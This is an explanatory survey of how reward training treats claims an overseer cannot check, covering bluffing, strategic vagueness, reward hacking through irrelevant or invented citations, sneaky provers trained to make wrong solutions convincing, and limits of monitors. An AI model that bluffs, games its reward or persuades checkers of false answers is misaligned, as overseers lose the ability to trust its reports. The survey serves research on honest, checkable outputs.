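# Training AI models to treat claims their overseer cannot verify differently from claims it can check

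## What it means for an overseer to be able to check a claim

Developers train large language models partly by reward. An overseer, which can be a person, a program or another model, scores the model's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. The overseer can confirm some of the model's claims and refute others, but there are some it can neither confirm nor refute. Those claims still need a score, even if the score is zero. Researchers want to know whether models learn which of their claims the overseer cannot check, and whether they then give the truth, a confident guess, something vague, or nothing.

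*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained small language models to read a Python function and say whether it is buggy or correct. One function in the set should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but an altered constant makes it compute a + (n − 2)d instead of a + (n − 1)d. A model that answers "buggy" must also give an input on which the function fails. For the progression that starts at 1 and goes up in steps of 2, the fifth term is 9 but the altered function returns 7, so an overseer can confirm the bug by running the function once. A model that answers "correct" can't offer comparable evidence, because tests can only reveal failures, and a function that has passed a thousand tests may fail the next. If training rewards "correct" whenever no test has failed, it also rewards "correct" on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. Answering "correct" on such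 a program is a bluff, which is an unverifiable claim that a model makes because it earns reward, although the model represents the claim as false or has no grounds for it.

### Checkable by whom

Both verdicts concern the same three-line function, and each is either true or false. Anyone who remembers the formula can spot the bug by reading the code, so whether a verdict can be checked depends partly on the overseer. A claim is checkable for a particular overseer if that overseer could confirm or refute it with the access, skill, time and money it has. Otherwise the claim is unverifiable for that overseer, regardless of whether it is true or someone else could settle it.

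Even within the code experiment, whether an overseer can check a claim depends on what it has access to. Every buggy program there fails a hidden test, so an overseer that ran the hidden tests could check exactly whether a program was correct. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately left those tests out of the reward to imitate the bugs that real test suites miss. The overseer they built therefore could not verify a claim of correctness that they could check themselves.

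Skill and time matter most when the overseer is human. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models the overseer as a person with limited effort, attention and expertise, who tires and sometimes makes mistakes when checking. A check that is easy for an algorithm can still be too hard for such a person. In the paper's running example, a model gives an organizer a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. If Lee is scheduled to give a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and join a panel at 10:15, the organizer can refute the claim by comparing those two entries. Confirming the claim requires checking the availability of every speaker and room, and then every pair of sessions that share a speaker or room. A script can do this in a moment, but a tired organizer may not do it at all, and checking a few randomly chosen requirements gives only partial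 confidence.

One overlap refutes the claim that a schedule has no double bookings, and one input that a program handles incorrectly refutes the claim that the program is correct, but no single observation confirms either claim. Whether an overseer can settle "this program is correct" therefore depends partly on whether it is true. Tests can refute the claim if they happen to hit a bug, but they can't settle it if the program has none.

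How easily an overseer can check a claim also depends on what the model attaches to it. If the model says only "This function is buggy", a weak overseer would have to search for the bug. If the model also attaches an input that makes the function fail, the overseer can check the claim by running the function once. An attachment like this is called a certificate. Quotations and proofs can also serve as certificates.

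### Verifiable by its wording

Fact-checking research uses "verifiable" in another sense, which is easily confused with this one. According to *AFaCTA* (2024), which uses language models to help annotators pick out factual claims, whether a sentence contains a verifiable fact depends only on its content and sometimes a little surrounding text. The sentence has to give enough detail to guide a search for evidence. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for scoring long answers claim by claim, keeps claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it, and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also admits statements that need some context. One can look up the memory bandwidth of a graphics card, but checking that two cards differ "relatively little" in bandwidth requires both numbers and a view on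 what counts as little.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, print the full test, which they took over from *FactBench* as instructions for a judge model:

- The claim must be specific and must identify everything it refers to. "The war" fails if nothing tells the reader which war.
- It must be objective. Words like "attractive" or "significant" fail unless the claim itself gives them a measurable meaning.
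- It must assert something about past or present events, conditions or characteristics. Speculation passes only if the claim states its own condition, as in "if X happened, Y would follow".

The judge has to decide from a claim's wording alone whether it can be checked. One of the example answers in its instructions is to pass the claim that the price of gold could drop if demand for gold jewelry disappeared, though it is hard to think of an overseer who could confirm this. Liu and Wang include the share of claims that pass this test in a training reward. This is a sensible way to get a model to write claims in a checkable form, but a claim can pass even if nobody has checked it or could check it.

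An experiment in *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) shows how much the two senses can differ. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A judge model then extracted claims under a wording rule much like that of *VERISCORE* and compared them with Wikipedia. In a random sample of articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported and 1.2% refuted. It could not settle the remaining 30.5%, although all of them had passed the wording rule. The articles came from following links outward from a single starting article. The unsettled share grew from 4% one link out to 43% six links out, while the refuted share never passed 2%.

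Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model still knows about obscure subjects and that the judge lacks the evidence to confirm its claims. They may be right, but nobody has checked the unsettled 43%, and obscure subjects are where one would most expect a model to make things up. Replacing Wikipedia with 133 vetted websites raised the share of sampled subjects with usable evidence from 57% to 78%, but the judge still could not settle 42.8% of the claims. The labels can also go out of date, since a later edit to Wikipedia can make an unverifiable claim checkable.

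A third scheme sorts whole tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, asks what information would fix the right output. Write X for the prompt and Y for the right output. The ratio

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

is the share of the uncertainty about Y that knowing X removes. The shortfall splits into two parts, 1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u. Further context could remove δ_r. Nothing could remove δ_u, because it comes from taste, or from who happens to be reading. When both parts are zero the task is fully verifiable, as with arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification. When only δ_r is positive it is "ideally verifiable": a retrieved document can settle a factual question, and more tests can settle a diagnosis. A positive δ_u makes the task unverifiable, and Majumdar puts creative writing and open-ended advice here.

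This scheme does not refer to an overseer, so its categories do not always match the definition used here. Code with a complete specification counts as fully verifiable, but an overseer who has only tests cannot verify the claim "this program is correct". The scheme also classes a sonnet as unverifiable, although anyone can count its lines.

### What the model knows

Whether the overseer can check a claim is one thing, and whether the model knows the truth is another. Together they make four cases. ("Knows" is shorthand, since a model can be more or less confident, and rightly or wrongly so.)

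When the model knows the answer and the overseer can check it, reward works as its designers hope, because the true claim is rewarded. If the model doesn't know the answer but the overseer can still check it, the model has to choose between guessing and admitting ignorance, and its choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Students face the same choice on an exam without negative marking, and they guess because a wrong answer loses them no marks.

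Training goes wrong when a model has information that its overseer cannot check, because an honest report and a bluff can earn the same score. Bottman and Oblomkov produced this case in a logic task, where a model had to say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the answer "it follows" even without a valid proof, and under some settings the model ended up giving that answer almost every time. Before this training, they had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They later applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed in this way. Given one goal that follows and one that doesn't, the probe still ranked the pair correctly 92 to 99% of the time, so the models' activations still distinguished the two even though their answers no longer did. The experiment used one 3-billion-parameter model and a synthetic task,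 but it shows that this can happen.

In the remaining case, the model doesn't know the answer and the overseer can't check the claim, so the most one can ask is that the model admit it doesn't know.

Factuality research has another four-way split that looks similar. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-ran five training methods, including FAITH, which classifies answers by whether the model has the knowledge and whether its answer reflects that knowledge. These categories describe how honest the model is being, but not whether anyone could detect a dishonest answer.

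### Silence, hedging and vagueness

An unsure model can abstain, hedge or be vague instead of asserting its best guess outright. Suppose it is asked when a bridge opened and leans towards 1947. It can abstain by saying "I don't know". It can hedge by saying "probably 1947", which keeps the content of the claim but expresses less confidence in it. Or it can be vague by saying "in the 1940s", a less specific claim that would be true in more states of the world. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes its account of hedging from linguistics, where a hedge signals how far the speaker is committed to a statement's truth.

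An overseer has to check the answers "1947", "in the 1940s" and "probably 1947" differently. If the bridge opened in 1948, "1947" is false and "in the 1940s" is true. "Probably 1947" is harder to check because one wrong answer doesn't refute a "probably". The overseer needs a long record to see whether the claims a model calls 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time. This match between stated confidence and results is called calibration.

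Liu and Wang give a good example of vagueness, about an 1886 strike in Chicago, in the material they use to teach models their format. The claim that police killed two demonstrators gets a confidence of 0.4, because sources disagree on the number, while the claim that they killed "several" gets 0.95. Their system drops every claim below 0.8 when it composes an answer, so it keeps only the vaguer claim. This is selective prediction, or answering only where confidence passes a threshold, applied to single claims. The vaguer wording is honest because it matches the model's confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains for this directly by fine-tuning models to give the most specific answer that their own repeated samples support, and to abstain when the samples don't agree enough.

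A model is being strategically vague when it has good grounds for saying 1947 but says "the 1940s" because an overseer is less likely to find a decade wrong than a year. A claim can also be so vague that it fails the wording test above, and an overseer that scores only verifiable claims would then skip it.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters compare answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards whatever the raters approved of, which can include false claims they had no way to check.

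In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model rates outputs using written instructions on what to favour and sometimes search results. This judge is inexpensive and draws on broad training data, but it makes systematic errors that a model in training can learn. Gaining reward by exploiting the overseer's errors instead of doing the task better is reward hacking. Amatya and colleagues found an example with a reward that credited any claim the evidence supported, even if it was irrelevant. After training, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

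Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses a program to check the model's output, either by comparing an answer with a known solution or by running code against tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that code can pass the available tests but fail on inputs the tests omit, and training then reinforces the error along with the correct answers.

### The price of a claim that nobody checks

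As an illustration, suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a claim that the overseer confirms, −3 for a falsehood that the overseer catches, and 0 for saying nothing. For a claim that the overseer cannot check, it receives a fixed reward u. The model maximizes its reward and can tell which of its claims the overseer will check.

If the model holds a checkable claim with confidence p, asserting it earns an average reward of p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 75%. At 60% confidence the average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model stays silent. Bottman and Oblomkov used a reward of this form on grade-school mathematics, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one. Under their reward, answering is better than saying "I don't know" when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), so a developer can set any threshold by choosing λ.

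An unverifiable claim has no such threshold. It earns a reward of u whether it is true or false, so its expected reward is u however confident the model is.

| Model's confidence | Checked claim | Unchecked, u = 1 | Unchecked, u = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 60% | −0.6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 | −0.5 |

With u = 1 the model asserts things it thinks are probably false. With u = −0.5 it keeps quiet about things it is all but certain of. At u = 0 it has no reason to prefer either, and habits from elsewhere in training decide. No value of u makes the model assert what it believes and hold back the rest. (Experiments that vary such a price on real models bear this out in part, with some surprises.)

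Setting the reward u more cleverly doesn't help much. The overseer can let u depend on anything it observes, such as the topic or the length of the answer, but then the model asserts every claim in the groups where u is high and none in the others. If u rises with stated confidence, the model learns to state high confidence. The overseer can't make u depend on whether the claim is true, because it doesn't know. In the logic task, for example, when a model says "it follows" and gives no valid proof, either the goal doesn't follow or it does and the model failed to prove it. The checker gets the same input in both cases, so any reward computed from its verdict must be the same.

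Moya and colleagues prove a general version. They take a verifier that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones, and compare a world in which all the accepted answers are correct with a world in which some are not. The prompts, answers and verdicts have the same distribution in both worlds, so the complete training record does too. Any monitor that uses only this record therefore raises the alarm equally often in both. No adjustment to training based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers. This rules out a guarantee, but a model might still be honest about unverifiable claims, for example because honesty it learned on checkable claims carries over. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are actually correct, which adds information that was not available to the verifier.

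Evaluators already choose values like u, sometimes without much discussion. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues count a claim that the evidence can't settle as half a wrong one in the score they use to find prompts that provoke errors. Scores that divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims count "not found" the same as "false".

The illustration assumes that the model can tell which claims the overseer will check. If the model knows only that a claim will be checked with probability c, any claim is worth c(4p − 3) + (1 − c)u. With u = 0 and any c above zero, this is positive exactly when p is above 75%, so the rule for checked claims would apply to every claim. The result therefore depends heavily on whether models learn to tell which claims will be checked.

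Researchers hold four main views on how to handle claims the overseer cannot check. Some want claims to carry their own evidence, so that fewer are uncheckable. Others would use checkable claims to train models to decline or state their confidence, and rely on the habit generalizing to the rest. A third group would use other models, as critics or debate opponents, to check what the overseer cannot. A fourth expects models to exploit whatever goes unchecked, however it is scored, and would focus on checks that a model cannot predict.

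## The view that claims should carry their own evidence

The simplest way to avoid rewarding bluffs is to reward a claim only when it comes with a valid certificate. The overseer then never has to score a claim it can't check. The model can earn more reward only by finding evidence, so training pushes it to supply evidence that lets the overseer check claims it otherwise couldn't. This also leaves the harder work to the model, as it should, because finding a counterexample or the right page is usually much harder than checking one.

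Bottman and Oblomkov tried this reward on their logic task, where both verdicts can be certified. A proof certifies that the goal follows, and a complete list of everything that does follow certifies that it doesn't. The reward was 1 for a verdict with a valid certificate and 0 for anything else. On goals that don't follow, the models gave the honest verdict 90 to 99.5% of the time throughout training, whereas models rewarded for unproved claims had collapsed on the same task. This is because no valid proof exists when the goal doesn't follow, so "it follows" is never rewarded, while a correct list is. The checker also accepted more of the models' lists after this training, 86% compared with 77% before, and 77% compared with 66% on a harder version of the task.

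### GopherCite

DeepMind had applied the idea to factual questions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes GopherCite, a version of the company's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher trained to follow each answer with a quotation from a web page. The system sends the question to Google Search and shows the model the pages it finds. The model then writes its claim, the title of a page and a passage from that page in a fixed syntax. While the model writes the passage, the software can restrict it to words that continue an exact stretch of the source, so it can't misquote.

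This settled whether the quotation was real, but people still had to decide whether it supported the claim. Paid raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They were also shown pairs of answers and picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained a reward model on about 33,000 of these comparisons and used its scores both for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of many sampled answers.

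On 115 factual questions, raters found the answers from GopherCite's best version plausible and supported 80% of the time, against 83.5% for reference answers and evidence that human annotators had picked out. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, the figure was 67%. GopherCite's language model always produced an answer, but the system could replace it with "I don't know" if the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When the system attempted only 70% of the questions, the figures rose above 90% for the factual questions and above 80% for the Reddit questions.

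Menick and colleagues acknowledged that a supported answer may still be false. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest they could see that such claims weren't literally true, and Menick and colleagues thought later work could narrow the gap by paying more attention to these cases. A harder problem is that a model can quote the slogan to support the false answer but has nothing to quote for the true one if no page states that Red Bull cannot make people grow wings.

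### Someone has to check the certificate

Current models are very good at quoting a source verbatim, which a program can check, but their quotations often don't fully support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of heart and diabetes guidelines, asked them 222 clinical questions, and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but a judge model found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For the best models, full support reached 72 to 78%. In most of the failures, the quotation supported some details of the claim but not others.

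However, the evidence was mostly in the guideline sections. When the researchers searched the same sections for further quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. They had not trained these models for the task, only prompted them, so a defender of certificates can fairly reply that a reward for full support would close much of the gap. Developers have started to train models in this direction. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes search agents rewarded for well-cited facts and for evidence that connects to the answer, as well as for a correct final answer.

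Web citations show the same gap. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had fourteen models write research reports and then fetched the pages they cited. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the stated facts only 39 to 77% of the time. When the models were allowed to search more, with the limit on tool calls rising from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links stayed as good as before. The share of supported facts depends a lot on the test, however. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78 to 94% on another benchmark.

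If the overseer counts citations without checking them, each citation is one more unverified claim. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, some only pretrained and some further trained on instructions and preferences. When asked for citations, the further-trained models invented many more, while the pretrained models invented fewer. The changes in their fabrication rates differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also built a scorer that judged citations only by surface features, ignoring whether they existed. It preferred the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, largely because they cited more. Training that rewarded the appearance of evidence could explain these results, but models that follow instructions better would also produce more citations on request. Naboulsi's answer to the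 title's question is "possibly, but not proven", because the study didn't vary the training reward.

### Prover-verifier games

A quotation can support a fact that somebody has written down, but the natural evidence for a mathematical answer is a worked solution, which the checker has to be able to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy went up, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and late in training became mostly unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

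To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a checker. The strong model is the prover, which writes solutions. A much smaller model, with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, is the verifier, which reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. They wanted the pair to have two properties:

- Completeness: the helpful prover writes correct solutions, and the verifier accepts them.
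- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

Testing soundness requires a prover that tries to cheat, so the prompt randomly assigns the prover a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover should convince the verifier with a correct solution when it is helpful and with an incorrect one when it is sneaky.

In each round of training, the researchers first train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using an even mix of the two from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then train a fresh copy of the prover against this verifier, using different problems. The next round's verifier is also trained on the wrong solutions that the previous verifier scored highly, so the sneaky prover has to find new ways to make wrong solutions convincing.

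To compute the prover's reward, the researchers take the verifier's score for a solution and subtract the average score of the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role. Call the result V′. A solution fits its role if it is correct and the role is helpful, or incorrect and the role is sneaky. The reward is then

- V′ if the solution fits its role and V′ is positive,
- −V′ if the solution doesn't fit its role and V′ is positive,
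- −1 if V′ is zero or negative.

The −1 makes being convincing the first priority in both roles. A reward that put correctness or incorrectness first worked less well. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning anything about mathematics.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and its errors became harder to spot. In one late example, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. The solution's only error is giving 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three.

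The researchers then tested the helpful prover's solutions on people. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and the main experiment collected about 16,000 judgments. Their accuracy and speed improved with each round of the prover's training, until they could judge its solutions just as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved far fewer problems. No contractor had taken part in the training, so the most encouraging result for this view is that making solutions checkable for a small model also made them checkable for people under time pressure. A pilot study also found some evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but its ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

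Training for checkability reduces a model's accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee report that the prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. OpenAI describes the loss as half of the performance gain.

The method also needs a verifier of the right size. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover stopped becoming harder to fool. A bigger limitation is that the researchers knew the correct answer to every training problem and used a program to check each final answer when computing the reward. The hope is that a prover trained this way will keep writing checkable solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues used a single dataset and did not test this.

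### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model find the answer and training another to write it up. They also wanted this split because training a model's own reasoning to look good to a checker might teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee carried out the idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (February 2026). They first trained a solver, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, only for correct answers, and then froze it. A second copy of Llama 2 became the translator, which rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier can check.

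The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and argue for it convincingly. The sneaky translator sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones from both roles. As in the earlier game, V′ measures how far the verifier's score exceeds the average for comparable attempts. The faithful translator receives −2 if it changes the answer or if V′ is zero or negative. Otherwise it receives V′ when the solver was right and −V′ when the solver was wrong.

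Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues had required the prover to be correct on every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation whenever the answer is correct. The solver can therefore be wrong on some problems, and the verifier should then reject its solution. Kim and Lee prove that, in an idealized version of the game, the equilibria are exactly the cases where the translator is faithful and both soundness and this new form of completeness hold.

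On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator got 56.9%. A prover that Kim and Lee trained in the older way got 22.3%, and the untrained model got 9.6%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because a translator that copies the answer 99.8% of the time can hardly lose accuracy, and so the tax disappears almost by construction. It matters more whether the translations are easier to check, and the evidence for that is thin. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and Kim and Lee observed that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured, but they ran no test with people. They also point out that their older-style prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may explain part of its low score. Splitting the two jobs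 still seems like the right design, because a certificate only has to show that the answer is correct, not how the model found it.

### Valid certificates that mislead

A certificate can be valid and still not answer the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that said so. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible. The supported but irrelevant claims that Amatya and colleagues found in model-written biographies are the same failure, in a case where the reward didn't measure relevance. Even when a proof assistant checks a theorem exactly, the formal theorem may not match the claim that someone made in ordinary language, as Zhang and colleagues note in their work on interactive proof.

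Selective evidence is harder to catch. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites one study and leaves out several others that failed to replicate it. GopherCite's training could not have penalized this reliably, because the reward model was given only the quotation the model had selected from a page. The researchers limited the reward model's input to match what human users see.

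In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had thirty people check machine-written answers against sources that sometimes contradicted the answers. Participants found 27.9% of the contradictions when given links to whole documents, 23.4% when given only the sentences that supported each claim, and 51.9% when also shown the contradicting sentences. The study is small, but it suggests that one-sided evidence can make readers feel they have seen everything relevant. Menick and colleagues propose having a second model look for quotations against the claim, and debate experiments already use verified quotations this way.

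### Truths without a short certificate

Some true claims have no concise evidence. Menick and colleagues mention two examples, "No US President was ever an AI researcher" and "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'". Supporting the first would take a list of every president's occupations, and supporting the second would take a count. A system that accepts longer certificates could handle both, since a program can do the counting, but someone would then have to check the program.

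Longer certificates also give a human checker more chances to make a mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' conference example, a review rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails. If the schedule has 200 requirements and the organizer judges each one correctly 99% of the time, a flawless schedule has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of passing a full review. Checking only one requirement at random makes a false alarm much less likely, but if the schedule contains a single conflict, the organizer has only a 1 in 200 chance of picking it.

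Other claims can be certified on one side only. A model reviewing Python code can prove that a program is buggy by giving an input on which it fails, but it has no similar way to prove that a program is correct. If only certified claims are rewarded, the model gets nothing for saying "correct" and loses nothing by calling every program buggy and guessing at an input. A developer who wants the model to say when code works must therefore reward that verdict without checking it, and risks rewarding bluffs.

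Taken strictly, the view would rule out much that people want to know. It would rule out most reassurances, such as that a program has no bugs or that a drug has no dangerous interactions, because these usually rest on a search that found nothing. It would also rule out common sense that nobody has written down, such as that drinking Red Bull doesn't give people wings, and obscure facts that a model remembers from training but can't trace to a source. Kirchner and colleagues add that some knowledge is hard to put into words. People recognize faces easily, for example, but struggle to explain to anyone else why a face belongs to a particular person. Even "I don't know" doesn't carry its own evidence, since an overseer can't easily tell whether a model is ignorant or reluctant to answer.

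Defenders can accept some of these losses. In medicine or law, a system that makes fewer claims but proves them may be worth having, and a missing certificate can itself be informative, as economists who study disclosure have long argued. Defenders can also weaken the rule so that the model can still make useful claims without certificates, as long as it labels them and earns no reward for them. But if all such claims earn zero, the reward doesn't favor true ones over false ones, so the model's honesty in uncertified claims would have to come from another source.

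## The view that models should decline or state their confidence

Some researchers would have models decide what to say based on their confidence. A model has some degree of confidence in every claim it could make, including the many that no quotation or proof will support. It would assert what it is sure of and otherwise decline or state a probability, whether or not the overseer could detect an error. It would therefore still state an obscure fact that it remembers well but can't trace to a source.

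Models often show signs of uncertainty that they fail to act on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. The inconsistency alone was a good reason to say "I don't know", because it showed that the model was guessing. Supporters of this view want models to be scored so that "I don't know" is the best response in such cases.

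### Chow's rule

The basic rule, which Bottman and Oblomkov's reward on grade-school mathematics follows, dates from 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should reject an input instead of risking an error. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error. If its answer is correct with probability p, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L.

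Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer when

p > L/(1 + L).

With L = 1, an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, and the threshold is 50%. An answer given with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, and one given with 40% confidence has an expected score of −0.2. With L = 3 the threshold rises to 75%, as in the earlier illustration, and with L = 0 it falls to zero, so the model should answer everything. A grader who dislikes negative marks can get the same 75% threshold by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 0.75 for "I don't know".

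The choice of L sets a trade-off between two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Imagine a model that faces 100 questions and holds its answers to 40 of them at 95% confidence, 30 at 70% and 30 at 30%. If those confidences are accurate, its average results under three policies are:

| The model answers | Coverage | Risk | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
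|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 100% | 32% | 68 | 36 | −28 |
| above 50% confidence | 70% | 16% | 59 | 48 | 26 |
| above 75% confidence | 40% | 5% | 38 | 36 | 32 |

The best policy depends on the penalty. Neither coverage nor risk alone is enough to judge a model, since a model can bring its risk close to zero by answering only one easy question.

The rule only works this well if the model tends to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. If it gave all 100 answers 68% confidence, it would still be calibrated, but the rule would have it answer either every question or none.

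### Stating a probability

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on who will use the answer. A doctor needs a different threshold from someone at a pub quiz. The model could instead state a probability and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer. The overseer then needs a scoring method that doesn't reward the model for exaggerating its confidence.

The Brier score has this property. Let z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the probability that the model states. The penalty is (q − z)². If the model's true confidence is p, the average penalty is

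p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its actual confidence. A model that is 60% confident expects a penalty of 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.40 if it says 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between q and z, the same model would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so it would do better to claim certainty.

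The Brier score alone doesn't favor correct answers, because a model can earn a perfect score by giving absurd answers and stating 0% confidence in each. Developers therefore add a point for correctness, which makes the reward z − (q − z)², where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the model states its true probability p of being correct, the reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true probability.

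This combined reward is closely related to Chow's rule. Suppose the overseer draws a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 after the model has stated q, and counts the answer only if q exceeds t. A correct answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The average over all thresholds is exactly half the combined reward. A model that overstates q will answer at some thresholds where it should have abstained, and one that understates q will abstain at some where answering would have had the higher expected reward.

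### Grading that teaches guessing

Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

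Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by these scores, so in effect they select for guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini is better by accuracy, but with a penalty of L = 1 for each wrong answer, it would score about −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

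Larger models won't be able to answer every question, because some have no answer that a model could find. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes this point and concludes that models can still avoid hallucinating, because they can always abstain.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, using established benchmarks instead of a new hallucination test. A model could then guess when the instructions favor guessing and abstain when they don't. To see whether this would change developers' incentives, they tested a simple safeguard on four models, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard looked harmful under ordinary grading, where Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of L = 1, the same safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to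 0.55, and the other three models' scores also rose.

The argument about incentives seems right to me­asure by the arithmetic alone, but it doesn't establish how much of today's hallucination comes from leaderboards.

Developers can train with one reward and report results under another, and GPT-5-mini's many abstentions show that at least one developer already accepts somewhat lower accuracy for fewer errors. In ordinary use, people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model also needs a sensible default.

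### Penalties in the prompt

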